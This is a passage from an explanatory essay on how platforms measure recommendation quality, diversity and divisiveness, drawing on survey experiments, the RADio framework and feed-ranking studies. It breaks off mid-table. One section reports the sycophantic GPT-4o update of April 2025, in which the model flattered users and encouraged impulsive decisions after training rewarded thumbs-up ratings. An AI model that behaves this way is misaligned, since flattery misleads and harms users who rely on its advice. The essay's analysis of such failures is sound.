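It is less clear how long a test needs to be. A three-month holdout would have caught YouTube's reversal, but Facebook's could have come at any point between one month and two years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025) proposes holdouts of at least 12 months, with published results and independent audits. That seems about right, but two well-known reversals are a small and flattering sample, because companies like to talk about the times when the responsible choice also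 helped the business. A long test of a penalty on angry political posts might show a permanent loss.

### Asking people about single posts

Quality scores ignore differences between viewers, and item-level surveys bring them back. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent example from Reels, Facebook's short-video feed:

1. The system picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The viewer answers on a scale of 1 to 5. This produces thousands of answers a day.
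2. Meta gives some answers more weight than others, to correct for the fact that certain kinds of people tend to ignore surveys.
3. It reduces each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the main system's existing predictions, such as the probability of a like.
4. The small model can now estimate an answer for any viewer and any video .
5. That estimate goes into the value model. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost and videos with a low one move down.

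Before this, Meta guessed people's interests with hand-written rules. Viewers agreed with 48% of the matches identified by the rules and 63% of those identified by the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The improvement in ratings is the least surprising result, since Meta was now ranking by predicted ratings.

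Predictions of survey answers are usually poor, but they are still useful for ranking. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people gave. In the earlier example with normally distributed values, a platform that kept the top 1% of posts by a perfect measure would gain 2.67 standard deviations of value. With a correlation of 0.2 it would gain 0.53, a fifth as much. The true gain could be somewhat higher, because one tap on a five-point scale only roughly records what somebody thinks.

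Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants at the workshop had often found large differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make people angry. When asked whether something was "worth your time", most people choose one of the top two answers, because the standard is easy to meet. YouTube avoided this problem by using a scale of "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

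People can also answer sincerely and be wrong. Cunningham, who used to work at Facebook, says that users often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", and that answers to most such questions closely follow engagement. But in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Perhaps people give high ratings to the false stories they believe and low ratings to the ones they don't, in which case the overall effect would depend on how many of each are circulating.

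### "Good for the world"

Facebook tried asking users "Is this kind of post good for the world?", which invited them to think beyond their own enjoyment. An internal analysis in 2020 found that users rated the 1 or 2% of posts with the widest reach worse than average. According to former employees, Facebook chose this wording because the answers were consistent with its existing measures of misinformation.

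According to Cunningham, when platforms want to show less of certain kinds of content without being seen to judge it, they commonly try out survey questions until the answers support the cut. In 2020, he says, Facebook told its News Feed engineers to avoid words like "trust" and "quality" and to talk about user preferences instead. Checking a survey question against other measures is reasonable, but a company that picked its question this way can't present the answers as independent evidence of what users want.

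Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and demoted them. According to the New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, this reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had but didn't reduce sessions.

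Visits might have recovered if Facebook had kept the stronger version for longer, as watch time did at YouTube. But they might also have stayed low, because people tire of clickbait faster than of arguments.

### Asking people whether they will come back

A company that judges every survey by its effect on visits may as well ask people about visits directly. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and six other Meta researchers showed people a video and asked how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, plus similar numbers for two older questions, and tested which answers helped to predict whether a person would return the next day.

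| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. The team then trained a model to predict the answers, boosted videos with a predicted probability above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38 and left the rest alone. In a 14-day test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reports by about 1.4%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000, an increase barely larger than its margin of error.

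The five-point gain in prediction may have brought only a 0.03% gain in visits because people's answers about returning mostly reflect something other than the video. Somebody who loves the app will say they are likely to return, and then return, whichever video they have just seen. By contrast, answers about interests hardly helped to predict who would return, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels by them improved retention.

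The question also makes the survey a better measure of the company's goal and a worse measure of the user's. The man who watches celebrity arguments every evening and wishes he watched science instead could truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish longer-run value to users.

### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots have a similar problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

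According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt during training, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets their relative weights, much as a platform sets the weights in a value model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

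Each change had looked good separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably made the shift worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This was a company's quick diagnosis of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed, but it is plausible. A user who is told that quitting their job is a brilliant idea can press thumbs-up right away, but won't find out for months whether the advice was good.

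The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. However, the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just begun to reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing that those ratings had become misleading.

Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were worried about its tone, but they were not specifically checking for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

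OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to what testers notice. The second promise is the most important, because it lets a person's judgement override the measure. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is the right target, but it has the same problem as retention in a feed. If someone is dissatisfied with ChatGPT in June, it's hard to know which of the answers they got in April to blame.

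In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. The risk is greater for a chatbot than for a feed, because a feed can only promote flattering posts that somebody has already written, while a chatbot can write new flattery for each user. The ratings also come only from users who choose to give them, so they lack the random sampling that makes surveys useful. A thumbs-down is still informative, because it usually means that something went wrong. It seems safer to use the ratings to find bad answers than to reward the model for getting approval.

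### How much a new proxy adds

Platforms usually add a new measure to the ranking formula and rarely replace an old one outright. How much the addition helps depends on how much the new measure overlaps with those already there. In the earlier invented figures, engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with retention and a second measure has one of 0.2. The table shows how much more retention the platform gains from ranking when it adds the second measure with the best possible weight.

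| Correlation between the second measure and engagement | Extra gain from adding it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −0.3 | 42% |

This helps explain why quality scores have done so well. They tend to be high where engagement is low, so they correct for its errors. If Cunningham is right that most survey answers closely follow engagement, a typical survey adds little, however sensible the question sounds. A platform would learn more from questions whose answers it couldn't predict from engagement. Rare signals can also be useful. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but when the company used such feedback to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%.

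People adapt to better proxies too. Soon after YouTube switched to watch time, some creators shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, while others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't work because the system measured the whole viewing session. Surveys are harder to game because creators can't choose who answers, but a creator can still ask loyal fans to give generous answers. Viewers can also push ratings down, as they did when many disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest the company's policies.

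A better proxy also doesn't change which trade-offs the company will accept. Facebook had a working measure of which posts people thought were bad for the world, but used it only to the extent that it didn't reduce visits.

Surveys may be most useful when platforms don't use them to rank content. YouTube once asked people what the biggest problem with their homepage was, and the most common answer was that it showed too many videos they had already watched. Linden (2024) reports that when YouTube showed fewer of these, people watched fewer videos from the homepage but more on YouTube overall, so a homepage team that judged the change only by views from the homepage would have dropped it.

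## Measuring diversity

Variety is the obvious remedy for the repetition that YouTube's users complained about. Before a platform can add it to a ranking formula, somebody has to decide what should vary, and that decision often determines which of two feeds counts as more diverse. The platform can then calculate variety for any feed immediately, without a survey or a holdout.

### Five common measures

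| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-list diversity | Sum of d(i, j) over all pairs of posts ÷ number of pairs | How much the posts in one feed differ from each other |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | How evenly the posts in one feed divide among categories |
| Gini coefficient | Sum of the gaps between sᵢ and sⱼ over all i and j ÷ 2N | How unequally N producers share the audience |
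| Coverage | Items the system recommended to at least one user ÷ all items | How much of the catalogue reaches anybody |
| Calibration | Σ h log₂(h ÷ q) | How far a feed departs from the user's past interests |

Here d(i, j) is the distance between two posts, p is a category's share of the feed, and s is a producer's share of all viewing. In the last row, h is a category's share of what the user read before and q is its share of the new feed.

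Entropy is 0 bits if every post falls in one category, 1 bit for an even split between two categories and 3.32 bits for an even split among ten. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all producers get equal shares and close to 1 when one producer gets everything, so a higher value means less diversity.

Harald Steck's *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018) gives a formula for how closely the mix of topics in a person's recommendations matches the mix in what they have read. A score of 0 means a perfect match. If 70% of what somebody has read was about football and 30% was about cooking, their recommendations would score 0 if they had the same split.

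| New feed | Entropy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 90% football, 10% cooking | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 70% football, 30% cooking | 0.88 | 0 |
| 50% football, 50% cooking | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Calibration keeps cooking in this reader's feed when other topics might otherwise crowd it out. It adds no variety for someone who has only read about football, because an all-football feed matches their history perfectly.

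### Two feeds, each more diverse than the other

A debate feed might have ten political posts, five from each of two viewpoints, while a magazine feed might have ten posts on ten topics, all from one viewpoint. Intra-list diversity depends on the distance between posts, which here is 0 if two posts share a category and 1 if they don't.

| | Debate feed | Magazine feed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
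| Viewpoint entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Intra-list diversity by topic | 0 | 1 |
| Intra-list diversity by viewpoint | 0.56 | 0 |

The magazine feed has more diverse topics, while the debate feed has more diverse viewpoints. Adding the two entropies doesn't settle which feed is more diverse overall. The magazine feed would have the higher total, 3.32 bits to 1, but only because the example has more topics than viewpoints. Dividing politics evenly into five subjects, such as tax and migration, would raise the debate feed's topic entropy from 0 to 2.32 bits without changing any posts.

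Besides topic and viewpoint, diversity can be measured by frame, meaning the angle from which an article treats its subject. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) and *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) both work with frames. Ten articles on migration, for example, might all focus on crime, or some might focus on wages or family life instead.

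### What a platform offers and what people take in

A diversity score also depends on where it is measured. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) tracked article categories through six days of MSN News logs from 2019.

| Category | Share of all articles | Share of articles shown | Share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 30.0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| Sport | 31.5% | 11.6% | 12.5% |
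| Lifestyle | 4.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Sport made up almost a third of the articles but only about an eighth of what readers saw. Most of the change in sport's share happened before anyone clicked. Clicks don't always match what readers see so closely, though. In data from a separate day, sport was 16.3% of what readers saw and 24.6% of what they clicked.

None of these columns measures what readers understood. A reader can open an article by a political opponent, read two lines and still have the same opinion of its author.

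*Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this point. For three months around the 2020 American election, the researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of some of the roughly 23,000 consenting users who took part. Those users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. They didn't differ measurably from the control group on any of eight planned measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

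This is strong evidence that a moderate change in exposure doesn't quickly change adults' political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about understanding, since people may understand their opponents' arguments better without liking their opponents more. Three months in the middle of an election is also a short time to undo years of habit.

Research on echo chambers often conflates different measures of diversity. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that traces disagreements about whether echo chambers exist to differences in what researchers measured, such as exposure, friendship networks or attitudes. Two studies can therefore both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions about the same platform.

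### Diversity for one person and across an audience

Suppose ten people each get ten posts on a single topic, with a different topic for each person. Every feed has a topic entropy of 0 bits, but the hundred posts together have 3.32 bits. If all ten people get the magazine feed instead, each person sees ten topics, but the group sees only ten different posts.

A Spotify experiment with podcasts produced a milder version of the first pattern. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) gave one group of users recommendations based on their music listening, and another group the podcasts most popular with people of similar demographics. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%, reduced the diversity of the average person's listening by about 11.5%, and raised diversity across all listeners by about 6%. A company that tracked only the last figure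 could report that its recommendations had made podcast listening more diverse, even though the typical listener's choices had narrowed.

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how closely related the songs in each user's listening were. They found that listening driven by recommendations was associated with lower diversity, and that users whose listening broadened over time did so by relying less on recommendations and choosing more for themselves. This doesn't prove that the algorithm narrowed anyone's taste, because people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. In a randomised experiment, recommendations worked better on users with narrower listening. A team that judges recommendations by how much people play them will therefore see its best results among the users with the least varied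 taste.

Whether streaming narrows taste at all depends on the comparison. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify began listening to a wider range of music. It also found that listeners became less alike, after adjusting for the fact that longer playlists overlap more by chance. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that popular French radio stations repeated themselves more than users of music platforms did, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

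Measures of concentration can disagree even when they describe the same audience. Zielnicki and colleagues used their model of Netflix viewing to estimate how the replacement algorithms would change the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares. Higher values of either measure mean more concentration.

| Replacement | Change in Gini | Change in HHI |
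|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| The kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | +1.1% | +37.5% |

Showing everyone the same hits would not reduce diversity as measured by the Gini coefficient. This can happen because the coefficient is already close to its maximum when most of a catalogue gets almost no viewing, so it barely changes when viewing shifts among the hits. For example, if ten titles out of 1,000 share all the viewing equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.99 and the HHI is 0.10. If only seven titles share it, the Gini coefficient rises by 0.3% to 0.993, while the HHI rises by 43%.

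### Four theories of democracy

One response to this disagreement is to ask what diversity is for. The legal scholar Natali Helberger set out four theories of democracy, each with a different role for news. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned these theories into requirements for a news recommender. They call the approach normative because it starts from what news ought to do for citizens.

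| Theory | Match the reader's interests? | Same stories for everyone? | Viewpoints | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Yes | No need | No rule | No rule |
| Participatory | Only loosely | Yes | In proportion to their prevalence | Some emotion |
| Deliberative | No rule | Yes | Equal | Calm |
| Critical | No rule | No rule | More for the least heard | Emotional |

According to the liberal theory, citizens know best what they need, so a feed of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if they chose it freely. According to the participatory theory, citizens have a role in public life, so they should hear about the main issues of the day. People should weigh opposing arguments under the deliberative theory, and hear from groups that the powerful ignore under the critical theory.

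Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) then built RADio, a framework that puts such requirements on one scale. It compares two mixes, P and Q, such as the viewpoints in the available articles and those in the recommendations:

distance = √[½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)]

M is the average of P and Q. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. RADio can also weight each article by one divided by its position, so the top article counts ten times as much as the tenth.

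Suppose 60% of the available articles express one viewpoint, 30% a second and 10% a third, and the feed has the same mix. The table does not account for the order of the articles.

| Theory | Target mix | Distance of the feed from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 |
| Deliberative | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.28 |
| Critical | 11%, 22%, 67% | 0.55 |

The same feed can be ideal under one theory and far from ideal under another. RADio requires an organisation to state openly which feature it cares about, which mix it wants to compare the feed with, and whether the distance between the two should be small or large. An editor can argue with those choices more easily than with a number labelled "diversity".

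### What the framework leaves open

Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the four theories inherently better and leave the choice to the media company. This works for a newspaper with editors and a stated mission, but less well for Facebook, whose users disagree about what democracy requires and never agreed to let the company decide for them.

A large RADio distance can mean that a feed underrepresents a group or that it overrepresents it. Suppose 20% of the people mentioned in the available articles belong to minority groups. A feed that never mentions them is 0.33 away from the available mix, and so is a feed in which they make up 57% of the people. The 2020 version of this measure used a ratio that distinguishes the two, giving 0 for the first feed and about 5.3 for the second. An organisation that adopts RADio's distance should also publish the underlying percentages.

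Measuring diversity also requires identifying viewpoints and minority voices in thousands of articles. Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted a person as a minority voice if software recognised the name but couldn't find a matching Wikipedia page. That rule would count an unknown white businessman as a minority voice but not a famous Black senator. The researchers acknowledge that this is greatly oversimplified. Their framework also treats all categories as equally distinct, so it counts two left-wing parties as being as different as the far left and the far right.

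The tests on MSN News included a recommender that picked articles at random. It had the largest distance on every measure. For political viewpoints, its distance was 0.26, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the other systems. This is odd because a random selection should on average resemble the articles it came from. Chance variation in short lists may explain part of the result, but it affects the other systems too. If a larger distance meant better diversity, the random recommender would rank first.

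Newer systems can be designed to hit these targets. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a news recommender that samples articles to produce a chosen mix of political parties and emotional tone. The recommender got the top score on almost all the RADio measures, so diversity is fairly easy to optimise once somebody has defined it. The scores don't show whether readers would have opened the articles or learned anything from them.

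### Variety that nobody wants

Suppose a feed contains ten football posts, and the platform replaces the last three with a horoscope, an old weather forecast and a disguised advert. Topic entropy rises from 0 to 1.36 bits, even if the reader stops after the seventh post and sees none of the replacements. Weighting posts by position, as RADio does, cuts the gain to 0.70 bits, but the platform still scores higher for adding low-quality posts.

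Outsiders can exploit the measure as well. A publisher can split one website into ten brands, which makes the market look less concentrated. The copycat Facebook pages from Kosovo and Macedonia would each have counted as a separate voice. If software detects viewpoints by counting mentions of political parties, an article that mentions a rival party only to mock it will count towards balance. These are cases of Goodhart's law. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn of both gaming and "ethics-washing", where a company keeps a meaningless measure only for show.

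Despite these problems, there is a good argument for a rough floor on diversity, such as a rule that at least two of every ten political posts must come from each main side. The measure doesn't have to be precise, because any sensible definition would call ten posts from one party one-sided. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, anything the proxy leaves out falls to the lowest level allowed, so raising that level gives some protection. A floor also puts no further pressure on the ranking once the feed has met it, which makes it safer than a diversity score that the platform tries to maximise.

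But a system that ranks by engagement will fill the two places with whichever opposing posts get the strongest reaction. In the Twitter audit, the engagement-ranked feed contained more posts from the other side than the chronological feed, but also more hostility. A minimum requirement for opposing views would therefore have favoured the engagement-ranked feed over the calmer chronological one.

A rough minimum for diversity in a feed is better than none if the platform also limits which posts count towards it. The platform could exclude abusive posts, or choose posts that people on both sides approve of, which is the idea behind bridging. Without such a limit, a minimum for sources or topics is probably harmless, but a minimum for political viewpoints could make the feed worse. Auditors should read a sample of the posts that counted towards the minimum, because the diversity score doesn't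 show whether posts from the other side contained arguments or insults.

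## Measuring divisiveness

A platform has to recognise divisive posts to keep insults out of the places it reserves for opposing views, but people use "divisive" to mean several different things.

Here, a post is divisive if seeing it makes people on opposing sides more hostile to each other. Disagreement, by contrast, means that people hold different views. Incivility is how rudely someone expresses a view, and extremity is how far the view lies from the middle of public opinion. Affective polarization is how people feel about the two sides, so it is a property of people rather than posts.

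These things often go together, but three invented posts show how they can come apart.

| Post | Is it rude? | Do both sides like it? | Does it make the sides more hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calm case for legal abortion | No | No | Probably not much |
| "The idiots who run this railway have cancelled my train again" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A polite post with a misleading chart of crimes by the other party's voters | No | No | Probably |

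A measure of rudeness would flag only the railway post, which does no harm to relations between the parties. A measure of shared approval would score the abortion post and the crime chart alike, although a democracy needs people to argue about abortion.

### Why it is hard to rate a single post

The last column is the hardest to fill in, partly because the answer depends on who reads the post. A joke about a governor may infuriate his supporters and have no effect on people who already despise him, so even a perfect rating of the text alone would be incomplete.

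Any one post also has very little effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X in which some users saw roughly 100 fewer hostile posts over a week. They ended up about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 0.02 degrees per post. As with retention, an effect that small is practically impossible to measure.

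Some hostility is also deserved. A true report that a minister took bribes will make people feel colder towards his party, and perhaps it should. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a field test of five alternative feeds, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. That is a sensible aim, but a survey of how warmly people feel doesn't show whether their feelings are justified.

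### Rating the words

The quickest method is a text classifier, a model that reads a post and estimates how likely it is to have some attribute. Perspective, a widely used service from Google's Jigsaw unit, began by rating toxicity and now covers more than a dozen attributes. One of the feeds in the Challenge ranked posts by this formula:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Bridging is the average of six ratings: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Toxicity is the average of four ratings: toxic language, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a third group of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation.

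Suppose a worker writes that her employer kept her wages and that she is furious. If the classifier gives a probability of 1 to both personal story and moral outrage, and 0 to everything else, the post scores 1/6 − 1/18, or 0.11, because the credit for the story is larger than the penalty for outrage. If she also insults her employer, the post loses another 1/8 and scores −0.01, slightly below a post with none of these attributes.

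A classifier can rate a post before anybody has seen it, which makes it practical for ranking, but it can also do well in tests for the wrong reason. On test data, Perspective's nuance rating was higher for a nuanced comment than for one without nuance 88% of the time. Stray and colleagues dropped it from their formulas because it had mostly learned to recognise long comments. They also dropped the profanity rating, which flagged too many constructive posts.

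Piccardi and colleagues used a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, to look for something more specific than rudeness. It checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier researchers had identified as threats to democracy:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
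- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- wanting to keep one's distance from the other side
- judging politicised facts in a biased way

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four antidemocratic attitudes. This approach comes from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned survey measures of these attitudes into instructions for ranking a feed. In earlier tests, the model rating the posts agreed with trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. This shows that the model applied the definition consistently, but not that posts meeting the definition do harm.

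### Asking people how they feel

Researchers usually measure harm by asking people to rate each party's supporters on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40, which is about the average in the Challenge.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. It falls to 30 if this person starts to like the other side more and rates it 45, but also if they start to like their own side less and rate it 65. A feed that left everybody disillusioned with both parties would therefore count as a success. Both changes happened in the Challenge, to about the same extent, though neither was statistically significant by itself.

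A feeling thermometer surveys users, so its answers are hard to trace to particular posts. Piccardi and colleagues got somewhat closer by putting the question inside the feed, soon after the point where they had moved or added hostile posts. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 3.24 degrees warmer towards the other party when asked in the feed, and 2.11 degrees warmer in a survey the day after the experiment ended. The effect may fade quickly, but the two estimates are too imprecise for us to be sure that they differ.

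### Looking for approval on both sides

A third method ignores the words and looks at who approves of them. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system predicts each rating like this:

rating = constant + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

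The constant is the general level of ratings. The rater intercept is high for people who rate almost everything helpful, so their approval counts for less. The rater factor is a person's position on a scale of viewpoint, and the note factor is a note's position on the same scale. Their product is positive when the person and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval left after accounting for these other terms, and it is the bridging score.

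The system finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. People who tend to disagree end up with factors of opposite sign. The system also penalises large intercepts more heavily than large factors, so a note is credited with broad appeal only when viewpoint can't explain its ratings.

This invented example has 80 raters on the left, whose factor is 1, and 20 on the right, whose factor is −1. Ratings run from 0 to 1, the constant is 0.5 and every rater intercept is 0. The example leaves out the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

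| Note | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Notes A and B have the same average, but A gets no bridging score because only the left likes it. C has the highest average, but B has a higher bridging score. The left can't raise A's score by recruiting more raters, which is an advantage over counting likes.

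In a 2022 paper on Birdwatch, as the system was then called, Wojcik and colleagues concluded that it could inform readers and reduce the spread of misinformation. This is encouraging, but the evidence is about correcting false posts. A feed also has to rank arguments, jokes and family news, where approval from both sides may mean something different. And the method needs ratings from both sides, which most new posts don't have.

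One of the feeds in the Challenge used a language model to estimate ratings because real ones were scarce. The model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each political post, and the lower of the two scores became the bridging score. Stray and colleagues didn't systematically check these estimates against real people's ratings, so the experiment tested the effect of ranking by the model's estimates rather than by what partisans actually like.

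### What engagement ranking promotes

In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, engagement ranking favoured angry and hostile political posts. An experiment on Bluesky, an open network where outsiders can build their own feeds, suggests the same. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and the most prolific and extreme political users.

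Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained 5.1% more emotional, moralising and us-against-them content before the election and 23.1% more afterwards. It also contained 13 to 17% more toxic content. After the election, people on the engagement feed perceived about 4.5 points more dislike between the parties and enjoyed Bluesky less. The third feed contained about 6 to 7% less emotional and moralising content than the engagement feed, and people enjoyed it at least as much as before. However, it didn't significantly reduce animosity.

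Brady and colleagues tested whether a feed divides people by giving them a false picture of what everyone else finds acceptable. The engagement feed did make that picture less accurate, by about 5 points. Unexpectedly, though, people thought others were less tolerant of toxic political posts than they really were, so the error may not have encouraged them to be nastier. In any case, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement.

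In a study of X published in August 2026, Epstein and colleagues measured how well feeds matched the values that users professed. They rated posts collected in September and October 2024 on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while posts that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. The study drew a lot of attention for showing that X promotes "ragebait", which is slightly different, because a post can conflict with somebody's values without being hostile. For example, a gentle tribute to traditional family life might conflict with the values of a reader who prizes novelty.

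In the study, likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, but replies often went to posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn a lot from them, especially for Democrats. The study is observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know why Democrats were affected more (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). X might have more right-wing posts, or Democrats might reply more often to posts they dislike.

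Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the diagnosis. He said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that a 15-fold boost for replies to friends' posts had since cut ragebait by a factor of ten. JOPR found only a fourfold increase in the August code, and nobody outside X has verified the reduction. But it would make sense for the change to help, since people argue with strangers more than with friends.

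### Showing people fewer hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts directly in their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. After three days with no changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserting extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

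| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party the next day | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The symmetry is convincing because chance would be unlikely to move both groups in the expected directions by similar amounts. Three-quarters of participants also said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been adjusting their answers to please the researchers. The estimates are still imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. The changes in emotion had also disappeared by the final survey.

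This result seems to conflict with the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, where neither a chronological feed nor fewer like-minded sources changed how people felt about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that those experiments changed the order or source of posts without targeting the hostile ones. Gauthier and colleagues also found that a chronological feed on X didn't reduce affective polarization.

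The preprint found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small, but its figures don't quite justify that conclusion. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, which is more than a third lower. That gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a real loss that the experiment was too small to confirm. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version published in *Science* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts did spend less time on X and give fewer likes.

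### Five feeds on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Stray and colleagues asked other researchers to propose better ranking algorithms, chose three entries with expert judges' help, and added two of their own based on Perspective. A browser extension then applied one of the five algorithms to each participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, or left them unchanged. The experiment had 9,386 participants and ran for six months around the 2024 election, though participants had used their new feeds for only three to four months by the final survey.

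Effects on polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. A negative number means less polarization or a worse experience.

| Feed | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
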